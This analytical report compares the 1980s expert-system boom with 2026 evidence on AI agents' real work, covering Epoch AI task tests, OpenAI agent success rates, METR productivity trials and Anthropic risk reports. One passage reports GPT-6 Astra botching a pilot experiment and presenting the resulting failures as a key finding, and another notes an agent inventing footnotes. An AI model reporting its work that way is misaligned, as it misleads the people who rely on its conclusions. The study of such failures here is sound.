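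Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried a more direct test in February by giving AI agents three pieces of his own work. The first was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty settings. The agent's site worked, but many of its predictions were far from the original's. The second was to write an article from survey data. Ho gave two rounds of feedback, about forty comments in all, and still decided it would be easier to start again. The third was to move a finished article from a word processor to two websites, a dull job that takes Ho about two hours. One agent could not manage the copying and pasting, and another invented the footnotes. Ho had picked tasks he expected to be hard for AI, so the three failures don't show how well it would do the rest of his job. He gave each task a 5 or 10% chance of being something AI could do by the end of 2026.

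Epoch AI repeated the exercise on a larger scale in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models each attempted 11 tasks from the group's daily work, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt per task and no human help. Staff then marked the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work.

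The two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts that as failure because Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every result if an employee had submitted it, and because the models may have met mainly the easier requirements. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models, which would have misled anyone who read only its conclusions.

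In November Epoch AI tested six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores, but Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on Epoch AI's own work and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. A buyer who relied on the index would have expected the two to do this work about equally well.

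Could the 17 points be luck? Suppose the November round had about as many tasks as the October one, and the gap between two models typically varied by 25 points from task to task. The standard error of the average gap would then be

25 ÷ √11 ≈ 7.5 points

so the true gap could be anywhere from about 2 points to about 32. Fable 5.2 was probably better at this work, but the size of its lead is quite uncertain.

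In October, OpenAI's best model had also scored 65% on Epoch AI's work, with 169 on the index. Fable 5.2 had reached a record 174 on the index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, and OpenAI's newer model roughly matched it. So OpenAI's model had improved on the benchmarks but apparently not on Epoch AI's work, while Anthropic's had gained 17 points on that work in under a month. This comparison is reliable only if Epoch AI kept the tasks and the marking the same.

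Epoch AI's standard is also rather strict, since it defined 100% as work it could use without changes. A new employee's first draft might not reach that either, and Ho mentions that he usually gets a lot of helpful comments on his own articles. The MYCIN team could not interpret the program's 75% approval until it gave human doctors a similar test. For the fairest comparison, someone would mark the model's drafts alongside first drafts from several new employees, without knowing which were which.

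In November two Claude models reached the level Epoch AI would expect of a contractor in analysing a data centre. Before the October test, Epoch AI had dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the group now partly automates that step. Models did best on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis. In November their weaknesses were mostly in judgement: they reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts, had trouble picking out the main findings, and preferred their own work to better work by people. These weaknesses come mainly from the models, since they had the information and tools a person would have had. The ban on human help may also explain some of them, because a new employee who was unsure could have asked.

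A different set of tasks can reverse the ranking. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from fields where they expect AI to matter most, including chip design, finance and law. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they thought it was bad at software engineering. Epoch AI and Kan's team could both be right, because a model can be the best at contracts and only average at research reports.

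### How quickly the results go out of date

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on work that clients had paid for. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, in fields from architecture to video. Human graders compare the agent's work with the professional's and count a project as automated only if the agent's work is at least as good. This rule is stricter than Epoch AI's. An agent that met 65% of the requirements on every project would score 65% under Epoch AI's system and zero on the index.

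When the index came out, the best agent automated six of the projects, or 2.5%. About eight months later, in July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that the best agent, which used Claude Fable 5, automated 38 projects, or 15.8%. Part of the increase came from the Center's improvements to the software through which the models worked. The best agent still failed at about five projects in six, but anyone who had planned around the first figure would have been wrong by a factor of six within a year. On 8 November a reader commenting on Epoch AI's October article was still quoting the 2.5%.

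Ho's pilot is probably out of date too. In February he reported that agents were especially weak at jobs that involve looking at a screen and clicking. By October, Mantell and Stewart had reported that the best models could play Slay the Spire, a long strategy game, by clicking on the screen, and won over 90% of games at its basic difficulty. Six months earlier, the best models had struggled to win at all. At the hardest difficulty the best model won 20%, against an estimated 85% for top human players. Ho's failed attempts are therefore weak evidence that an agent can't publish his article now, though the game results don't show that it can.

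Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, takes the most favourable view of the current models. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asks whether Fable 5.2 is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and answers "almost". His evidence is his own use of the model, including some impressive work it produced from a single request. He acknowledges that his definition leaves out most jobs, in which computer work is only one task among many. With that limit, this is compatible with Epoch AI's results. A vendor who shortened his claim to "as good as most human experts" would be overclaiming.

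### What a success rate means for the person who delegates

Epoch AI and the Remote Labor Index chose their tasks for a test, but OpenAI's report of 18 November, *Research acceleration* (2026), covers tasks that the company's own researchers gave agents as part of their work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the report's main results. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 23% in March and 46% in October without anyone stepping in. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

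Success rates varied widely around the 46% average. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code for running finished models. A manager who expected 46% everywhere would trust the agents too little with the monitoring and far too much with the coding.

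The increase since March is harder to interpret because the researchers were also changing what they delegated. For example, if agents succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and 5% of the delegated tasks are easy, the overall success rate is 23%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and raise the easy share to 43%, the overall rate rises to 46%, although the agents have not improved.

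Something like this may have happened. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report with the same main title, described a notable increase in the use of agents to monitor runs, the kind of work at which they later did best. But it also described researchers delegating more ambitious tasks over time, which would lower the rate. Given how much models improved on other tests during 2026, better delegation is unlikely to explain the whole increase in the rate. OpenAI could check by giving a sample of the March tasks to the October agents.

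In the September analysis, an AI system judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the tasks whose outcome was uncertain. That could have made the agents look more capable than they were, since it is easier to tell whether a program runs than whether an experiment was worth doing.

A 46% success rate may sound too low to be useful, but that depends on how long it takes to check the work. Suppose a task would take a person T hours, an agent succeeds with probability p, and giving the instructions and checking the result takes c hours. If the agent fails, the person does the task from scratch. The expected time with the agent is c + (1 − p)T, so

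time saved = pT − c

The table applies this to a three-hour task with half an hour for instructions and checking.

| Success rate | Where it comes from | Average time saved | Longest checking time worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | All two-to-four-hour tasks, March | 11 minutes | 41 minutes |
| 46% | All two-to-four-hour tasks, October | 53 minutes | 83 minutes |
| 79% | Monitoring training runs | 112 minutes | 142 minutes |
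| 25% | Code for running models | 15 minutes | 45 minutes |

On these assumptions, the success rate doubled between March and October, but the time saved grew almost fivefold. A moderate improvement in a model can therefore turn a tool that is barely worth using into one that people use all day. The calculation also shows why a tool can fail to help an expert, who would finish the task quickly without it and might need a long time to check its output.

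The formula optimistically assumes that the checker notices every failure. GPT-6 Astra's mistaken finding about its own experiment would have passed a quick reading. Even in mathematics, where errors are unusually easy to establish, OpenAI released three manuscripts and withdrew them a day later because of a wrong sign.

A count of unaided successes also leaves out failing attempts that a person rescued, so it understates what researchers and agents achieve together. OpenAI found in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" meant doing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision, and some of the ratings came from Claude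 itself, so the 26% is not on the same scale as OpenAI's 46%.

### Medical advice for the public

OpenAI's researchers know a lot about both the agents and the work, whereas a randomised trial at Oxford tested people who knew little about either. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), by Andrew Bean and colleagues, describes the trial. Bean also led the review of 445 benchmark articles.

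The 1,298 participants read descriptions of medical cases from a set of ten written by doctors. They had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Bean's team randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source, such as a search engine.

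Given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either question.

The conversations show roughly where the other 60 points were lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds of them, so nearly half of the loss came from conversations in which the user never saw one. One reason was that users left out important details, as they did in the first message of about half of a sample of 30 conversations. MYCIN's evaluators had avoided this problem by giving the program written case summaries. The rest of the loss came from users who saw a relevant condition, usually among other suggestions, but did not include it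 in their final answer.

Users left out details partly because the models didn't ask the right questions. Doctors don't expect patients to know which symptoms matter, so they ask. A model that asked better questions could recover much of the first loss. The three models in the trial date from 2024, and newer ones may already do this. The second loss resembles a problem with the diagnostic programs of the 1990s. Eta Berner's team recommended those programs only for physicians who could pick out the useful suggestions, which members of the public usually can't do.

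The models alone chose the right action only slightly more than half the time, so even a user who followed their advice exactly would often have gone to the wrong place. Much of the weakness on actions was therefore in the models themselves, whereas most of the gap on conditions arose in the interaction between model and user.

Bean's team also tried a cheaper test, in which another language model played the patient. Neither these simulated patients nor the models' scores on medical exam questions predicted how real people would fail. A developer who relied on either would have expected the models to help.

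### Software developers, before and after

Descriptions written by doctors are still prepared tasks, even when ordinary people work on them. The evaluator METR ran a trial with people doing their own jobs. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), by Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues, followed 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for about five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI tools on each one. The tools were mainly a code editor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models.

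Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer.

This result fits the formula for time saved. The programmers knew their projects so well that the tasks went quickly without help. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions, and still had to read the ones they rejected. Their projects were large and had strict standards, many of them unwritten and therefore unavailable to the models. The same tools might well have helped a beginner, or an expert working on unfamiliar code. The slowdown reflects both the models' limits and the kind of work involved, so it should not be taken as a general effect of AI on programming.

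The first trial's result is also out of date. METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Ten programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more). For 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less (interval: 15% less to 9% more). Neither result alone rules out the possibility that AI had no effect, but the estimate for the original group had moved from a clear slowdown to a probable speed-up in about a year.

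METR thought even these figures were too low, because many programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30 and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them by hand, and others refused to take part. The trial therefore lost the tasks and people that AI was likely to help most. METR decided to change the design, since a randomised trial is difficult to run when hardly anyone will work without the tool. This reluctance makes the old 19% figure a poor guide to programming at the end of 2026, when the models are several generations newer. It doesn't prove that AI helps, though, because the first group of programmers had badly misjudged their own speed.

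The first trial's finding about self-assessment will probably hold up longer, because it concerns people rather than a particular model. The programmers misjudged the effect of AI by nearly 40 percentage points just after doing the work. Surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them may contain similar errors.

### From faster people to more output

Even when AI really does speed up a person's work, the organisation may gain much less. If a share f of a project can go s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole project goes

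1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. Suppose a study takes ten weeks, of which four are programming and six are running experiments and waiting for decisions. If AI makes the programming four times faster, the study takes seven weeks, a speed-up of about 1.4. If the programming took no time at all, the study would still take six weeks. OpenAI made the same point about its own laboratory in September: the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of the researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks.

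OpenAI nevertheless reports a sharp rise in its researchers' use of AI. In mid-August its research staff ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. By October the average was 5.7 per researcher. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, up from a little over $600 in August. Like sales of expert-system shells, these figures measure how much people use a product, not what they accomplish with it. OpenAI's researchers also ran a record number of experiments each, but they had more computing power than before, so agents may not be the only cause.

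Better evidence comes from a drop in requests for human help at OpenAI. Several teams used to hold regular sessions where researchers could get help with their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal help channels also declined, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had taken over the questions. This suggests that agents were solving problems that had taken up other people's time, though it doesn't show how much they sped up research. The researchers had mixed opinions. In interviews for the November report, they criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". But when OpenAI surveyed 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's staff in exchange for three months with the best agents. The choice was hypothetical, and METR's programmers show how unreliable such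 impressions can be.

One measure of an AI company's output is how fast its models improve. METR estimated on 5 November that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speedup. If so, the gain extended well beyond individual researchers to the company's main product. The effect is large and exceeds what most forecasts based on METR's first programming trial would have allowed. But METR had no comparison group, Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative, and models had already been doing best on clearly defined tasks.

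AI companies are also unusually well placed to benefit. Most of their work is done on computers, and they can often test an idea within days, while scientists in other fields have to grow cells, recruit patients or wait for time on a telescope. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026), by Codreanu and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that would let a scientist do the same work in 33 hours, or about 21% more work in the same time. The scientists estimated the savings themselves, and a company that sells AI co-wrote the study, so the figure may be too high.

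About 41% of the scientists also said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up the early stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking. This gap comes from the work surrounding the model, so a better model would not close it unless it also made the experiments faster. A model that only produced more ideas would widen it.

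But a backlog can grow even when AI is helping. A laboratory that used to come up with ten hypotheses a month and test all ten might, with AI, come up with fifteen and test twelve. Its backlog would grow by three every month, although it would be testing 20% more hypotheses and could choose the most promising twelve. Another laboratory's backlog might shrink because its scientists have stopped coming up with new hypotheses. To find out whether AI has made science more productive, researchers would need to count how many hypotheses laboratories test and how many hold up, which takes much longer than asking scientists how many hours they have saved.

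## How far the comparison with the 1980s holds

Critics of the AI industry often point to expert systems as a warning. The warning is usually brief, but it contains an argument, which we can set out as three premises:

1. In the 1980s, claims went beyond the evidence because builders ran the tests, people repeated success stories without checking them, and nobody counted the failures.
2. The same conditions hold today.
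3. Where those conditions hold, claims go beyond the evidence.

If all three are true, some current claims about AI are overclaims, and the people who made them will eventually have to withdraw them. Some critics go further and conclude that today's AI will fail as expert systems did.

### Testing the premises

The first premise describes the boom well, but its account of the causes is less certain. PROSPECTOR became famous through stories that nobody checked, and even people close to the industry had no count of failed projects. But builders who tested their own programs did not always exaggerate. The INTERNIST-1 team concluded from its own test that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use. MYCIN's team had outside specialists mark the answers blind in its study, and mostly kept to what the results showed. The larger overclaims came from people selling shells, and nobody could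 have tested the knowledge bases that would later be built with them. Because all three conditions were present in the same boom, we can't tell which did the most harm.

The second premise is about half true. AI developers still run most of the tests behind their announcements, and people still drop qualifications when they repeat findings. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled covered only well-specified tasks. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes the company as developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning the kind of task. In May, *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used another striking claim to argue for independent evaluation.

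Unchecked stories about failure spread in the same way. Ted Senator's paper for AAAI-26, a leading AI conference, compares the two booms, and its first lesson for researchers is to be careful about their claims. Yet he also writes that PROSPECTOR "was used to identify deposits of valuable metals", and that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots are failing. He names an MIT project as the source of the 95% figure, but gives no reference and does not define failure. A pilot might count as a failure because the software did not work, or because it worked but had not yet raised profits.

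Developers and researchers count failures more often than they used to. The Remote Labor Index shows how many freelance projects agents fail to complete, and OpenAI has published its agents' failure rates on different kinds of work. But these are counts of tasks, and reliable counts of how many whole projects fail at companies are still hard to find, which may be why figures like the 95% failure rate are repeated so widely.

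The biggest change is that outsiders now examine some developers' claims. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. In the 1980s, no outside group regularly examined expert-system vendors' claims in this way.

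However, evaluators depend on AI companies for access. METR (2026) based its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic did not veto or remove anything. METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but because of Anthropic's redactions, readers have to trust METR's judgement about most of the best evidence. Trusting METR is better than having to trust the company selling the model, but readers of the MYCIN study could see every prescriber's score for themselves.

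The third premise has good support. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a program from the hospital-software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. But the premise is too narrow, because poor checking can hide errors in either direction.

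### Claims that are too low

Anthropic wrote in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in a private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

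A measurement of 1.97 is consistent with "not yet 2", but a reader who saw only the public wording might have imagined 1.3 or 1.5, and could not have known that Anthropic thought 2 was plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

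A claim that a system has not reached some level needs evidence as much as a boast does. Sellers of expert-system shells in the 1980s had little reason to understate what their products could do. An AI developer wants to show customers high numbers but may prefer low ones in a safety report, where a high number can bring extra obligations. This does not mean that Anthropic misled anyone on purpose. METR could see the difference only because the company had shared the private version.

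Anthropic also had material for a much bigger claim. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The two figures are compatible. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole goes

1 ÷ (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2

times faster. An advertiser could have quoted the 12 and a cautious official the "not yet 2", and each would have had some evidence to point to.

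METR's estimate is also imprecise. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes models from other laboratories. Anthropic may therefore have been right, but it stated its claim more firmly than the evidence justified.

Some specialists outside the company seem to have underestimated the speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

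Tests can cause the same error when they are too easy. In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5 but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, as it had hoped to do. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) points out that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had also reached their ceiling by August. A score near the top of a test shows only the minimum a model can do, so anyone who treats it as the model's limit will underestimate the model.

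Sceptics have made larger mistakes of this kind. Thomas Haigh, a historian who attended the 2018 reunion of expert-systems pioneers, tested ChatGPT for a 2025 Communications of the ACM column, *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*. He used the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, one hiding a car and the others goats. The host then opens another door to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the remaining door. ChatGPT correctly explained that switching raises the chance of winning the car from one-third to two-thirds.

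Haigh then wrote six versions of the puzzle, each with a word or two changed so that switching no longer helped. In one version the host revealed the car. In another, both unopened doors hid cars. ChatGPT advised switching every time. This was a good test, like the altered arithmetic problems that researchers have used on other models. It showed that the program was repeating the usual answer to a famous puzzle without taking account of the changes.

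But Haigh concluded more broadly that ChatGPT was "just faking it", and that producing text one word at a time works against new ideas and insights. Trying six versions of one puzzle on one product in about 2024 could not establish that about the technology in general. By October 2026 language models were finding new mathematical proofs. Haigh's remark that few if any companies had yet demonstrated major cost savings from generative AI was much safer, because it described only the evidence available at the time.

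Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, distinguishes two claims made by people who expect superintelligence soon, one about the direction of AI and the other about its speed and scale. A sceptic can have good reasons to doubt the speed without denying the direction. Haigh's six puzzles provided little evidence about either claim.

### Why exaggeration does not imply failure

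The argument from history supports the modest conclusion that some present claims are stronger than the evidence for them. Whether the people who make such claims withdraw them depends on whether somebody checks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified after its own engineers examined the test problems, and a regulator made Workado stop advertising 98% accuracy. Feigenbaum, by contrast, was still defending his few hundred rules decades later.

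The stronger conclusion, that today's AI will fail as expert systems did, follows only if a technology fails when its sellers exaggerate. Haigh's examples count against this. Railways transformed the United States in the second half of the nineteenth century, even though overexcited European investors paid for far too many of them and railway companies struggled. In March 2000, investors who were right about the internet overpaid for shares in Cisco, which sold networking equipment, and briefly made it the world's most valuable company. Cisco has since dropped out of the top 50, although its sales and profits are higher than they were then.

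Exaggeration is weak evidence that a technology will fail, because sellers also exaggerate about technologies that succeed. Suppose, using invented figures, that sellers exaggerate in 95% of booms that end with the technology being abandoned and in 85% of booms that end with it being widely used. Learning that today's sellers exaggerate would then multiply the odds of failure by 0.95 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.12, which would raise a 50% chance of failure to only about 53%.

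Senator describes three ways a boom can end. In disillusionment, the technology disappoints, research money dries up, and people avoid the term AI in their proposals. In realism, the boom deflates slowly while people learn where the technology works, and the technology becomes one component of larger systems. In explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world. Senator thinks the expert-systems boom ended in disillusionment and the internet boom in explosion. He hopes for realism with language models and considers it the most likely outcome, though he does not rule out an explosion.

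These categories help describe a boom afterwards but not predict how one will end, because the same technology can fit more than one category. The internet transformed the world after a stock-market crash that looked like disillusionment. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts that the expert-systems market collapsed but companies kept using encoded rules, which sellers renamed "business logic" in the 1990s. So a fall in AI companies' share prices would not show which ending was under way. Senator also wrote before the mathematical results of 2026, which make the third ending much easier to imagine than it was in 2025.

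One of his observations about the 1980s does apply today. Expert systems often handled only a small part of a professional's job, such as diagnosis in medicine, so even a good program did little for overall productivity. The same kind of bottleneck can limit what a company gains from a language model.

### Differences that matter

The expert-systems market failed largely because each new subject needed its own expensive set of rules. XCON's rules, for example, covered only DEC's computers. A language model gets most of its knowledge from training on text, so its developer can train it once and sell it to customers in many fields.

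This advantage of learned systems was visible well before ChatGPT. In the 1970s, Fred Jelinek's group at IBM built speech recognition using statistics on which words tend to follow others. Much of the training text came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself in an antitrust case. Jelinek joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. By about 1992, statistical methods had replaced hand-written rules in much of language processing.

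Neural networks, which learn by adjusting many internal numbers, turned out to be even more general. In 2009 Geoffrey Hinton and two students applied them to speech recognition at Microsoft, and within months their network matched a system that had taken more than a decade to develop. In 2012 another network from Hinton's group easily won a major image-recognition competition.

Part of the old problem remains. A model is trained on what people have written down, but a company's staff also know things nobody has written down, such as which customers always change their minds. The experienced programmers in METR's first trial had this trouble with their projects' unwritten standards. But a buyer today starts with a system that already contains a great deal of knowledge, whereas the buyer of a shell had to supply all of it.

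Claims about AI are much easier to test today than claims about expert systems were in the 1980s. More than a billion people use AI, and any of them can try a model on their own question within a minute. The buyer of an expert-system shell might have to spend months writing rules before finding out whether it suited the job. Exaggerations about things users can easily judge should therefore not last long. A customer who asks for a working spreadsheet and gets a broken one will notice. But users are much worse at judging medical advice, or even how much time a tool has saved them, so wide use is better evidence that people like a product than that its answers are right.

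Revenue is stronger evidence of demand, because customers have to give up something else to pay. According to Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026, its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. American vendors of expert-system tools sold about $80 million worth in all of 1989, or very roughly $210 million in today's money, which Anthropic now earns in a little over a day. In the 1980s a few curious research departments could make a vendor look successful, but curiosity alone could hardly account for sales on this scale.

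The losses are large too. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent about $2.09 per dollar earned. Customers clearly want these products at current prices, but they may not be willing to pay enough to cover all the costs. Part of the spending goes on developing future models, so a company could cut its losses by slowing development and continuing to sell its existing models.

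Governments paid for much of the earlier AI research, and DARPA's change of plans hurt the whole field. Investors now pay for most of it. Senator puts investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985, and corporate investment in AI at more than $252 billion in 2024. These sums measure what investors expect. A larger boom can lose more money even if the technology works.

### Results that a computer can check

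The comparison with the 1980s is weakest where a claim comes with a complete proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption in computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy every condition in a list. Each condition involves up to three of the variables.

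Trying every combination takes up to 2^n steps, which for 100 variables is more than a million million million million million. Cleverer methods are faster, but the hypothesis held that even the best possible method must take at least about

2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c greater than zero

on the hardest cases. The refutation gives a method for which the exponent, as a fraction of n, shrinks towards zero as n grows. No fixed c can then work, however small.

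OpenAI published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step, so readers do not need to trust OpenAI, the model or a panel of specialists. People still have to check that the Lean statement means the same as the hypothesis, but that is far less work than checking the whole argument. According to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

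PROSPECTOR's famous test used a deposit that mining companies had already drilled, so the answer may have got into the data. The 3-SAT problem carried no such risk, because no finished answer existed for a model to memorise. The result was also unlikely to be a fluke of one system, because an internal Claude model at Anthropic had found the core of a refutation of its own ten days before OpenAI released its proof.

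The proof fully supports the claim "our model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis", but that claim is narrow. The hypothesis is only about how running time grows as problems get larger, so refuting it doesn't imply that the new method would beat existing programs on problems of practical size. Readers also can't tell from the proof how many other problems the same model tried and failed to solve. The claim "our model can do a mathematician's job" would need evidence from many more problems and from the other parts of the job.

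Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, draw a similar but more general distinction. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents wrote.

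Reviewers also reject many papers written by people, so it would help to know how they would have rated papers by doctoral students given the same assignment. Still, the result fits what METR saw in June, when Claude Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on in an open-ended research task.

Searching for a proof is about as open-ended as work can be, but a computer can check whether a proof the model proposes is correct. There is no equally conclusive check of whether a research paper asks an interesting question, so a developer that says its model does good research has to rely on someone's judgement. If that person works for the developer, the conditions are much like those of the 1980s.

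Kapoor and his co-authors also argue that how quickly people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than AI's abilities will. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. A drug company that has used a model for two years without bringing a new medicine to market may have believed an overclaim, or it may have good candidates waiting for trials.

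## Evaluation practices that would have exposed the gap earlier

Human judgement can be good evidence of a program's quality if the testers plan the test well, and some builders of expert systems learned early how to do this. By 1973 the MYCIN team had run about a hundred patients with bacteremia through the program, correcting the rules whenever a problem appeared. Two team members, Cohen and Axline, grew more and more impressed at the weekly meetings. Because critics already faulted AI research for relying on anecdotes, the team planned a formal test instead of publishing this praise.

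*The Problem of Evaluation* divides an expert system's development into nine stages, each with its own kind of test. The list is based on a 1975 paper by Shortliffe and Davis, and Shortliffe had contributed much of the same advice to the 1983 book *Building Expert Systems*. A vendor or buyer in 1985 could have read all of this. The last column of the table was added for this report and gives the strongest claim each stage seems to support.

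| Stage | What the builders do | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Design | State the goals and how they will measure success | None yet |
| First prototype | Run a few special cases | The approach is feasible |
| Refinement | Run informal cases and correct mistakes | The program handles cases its builders have tried |
| Formal test of advice | Have experts mark its answers on randomly chosen cases | Its advice is as good as experts' on cases like these |
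| Test with users | Give it to the people it is meant for | These people are willing to use it |
| Field test | Run it for a long period at one site | It works in daily use there |
| Follow-up study | Measure results before and after it arrives at new sites | It improves the work of people who did not build it |
| Changes for distribution | Adapt it to other machines | Nothing new until the builders repeat the earlier tests |
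| General release | Sell it, with firm plans for maintenance | Customers can rely on it while somebody maintains it |

According to the team, many systems never got past the refinement stage, and essentially none had been formally tested with users. Vendors were nevertheless selling to the general public. In *Validation of Expert System Performance*, Balci and Smith (1986) called most testing of expert systems "ad-hoc, informal, and in some cases of dubious value".

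Budget pressure probably limited testing more than ignorance of how to test did. *Performing and Managing Expert System Validation* (O'Keefe and O'Leary, 1993) cites a survey in which developers generally spent a much smaller share of the budget on testing than they had planned, because adding to the program seemed more important.

### Deciding what to test

The easiest practice is to write down the program's scope, including which cases it is and isn't for, what information it needs and who will supply it. Bobrow and colleagues advised knowledge engineers in 1986 to agree with the expert on where a program's knowledge stops applying. O'Keefe and O'Leary go further and require a defined scope before any statistical test, because "the system is valid" means nothing until somebody has specified the cases and the required level of performance.

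Nobody could have written such a scope for an empty shell, so a buyer who asked for one would have learned before paying that the vendor had no tested claim about the buyer's problem. A written scope has limits, though. MYCIN was meant for patients with certain infections, but it depended on a doctor to recognise those patients. Sellers can also advertise a wider scope than they have tested, as Workado allegedly did with its AI detector.

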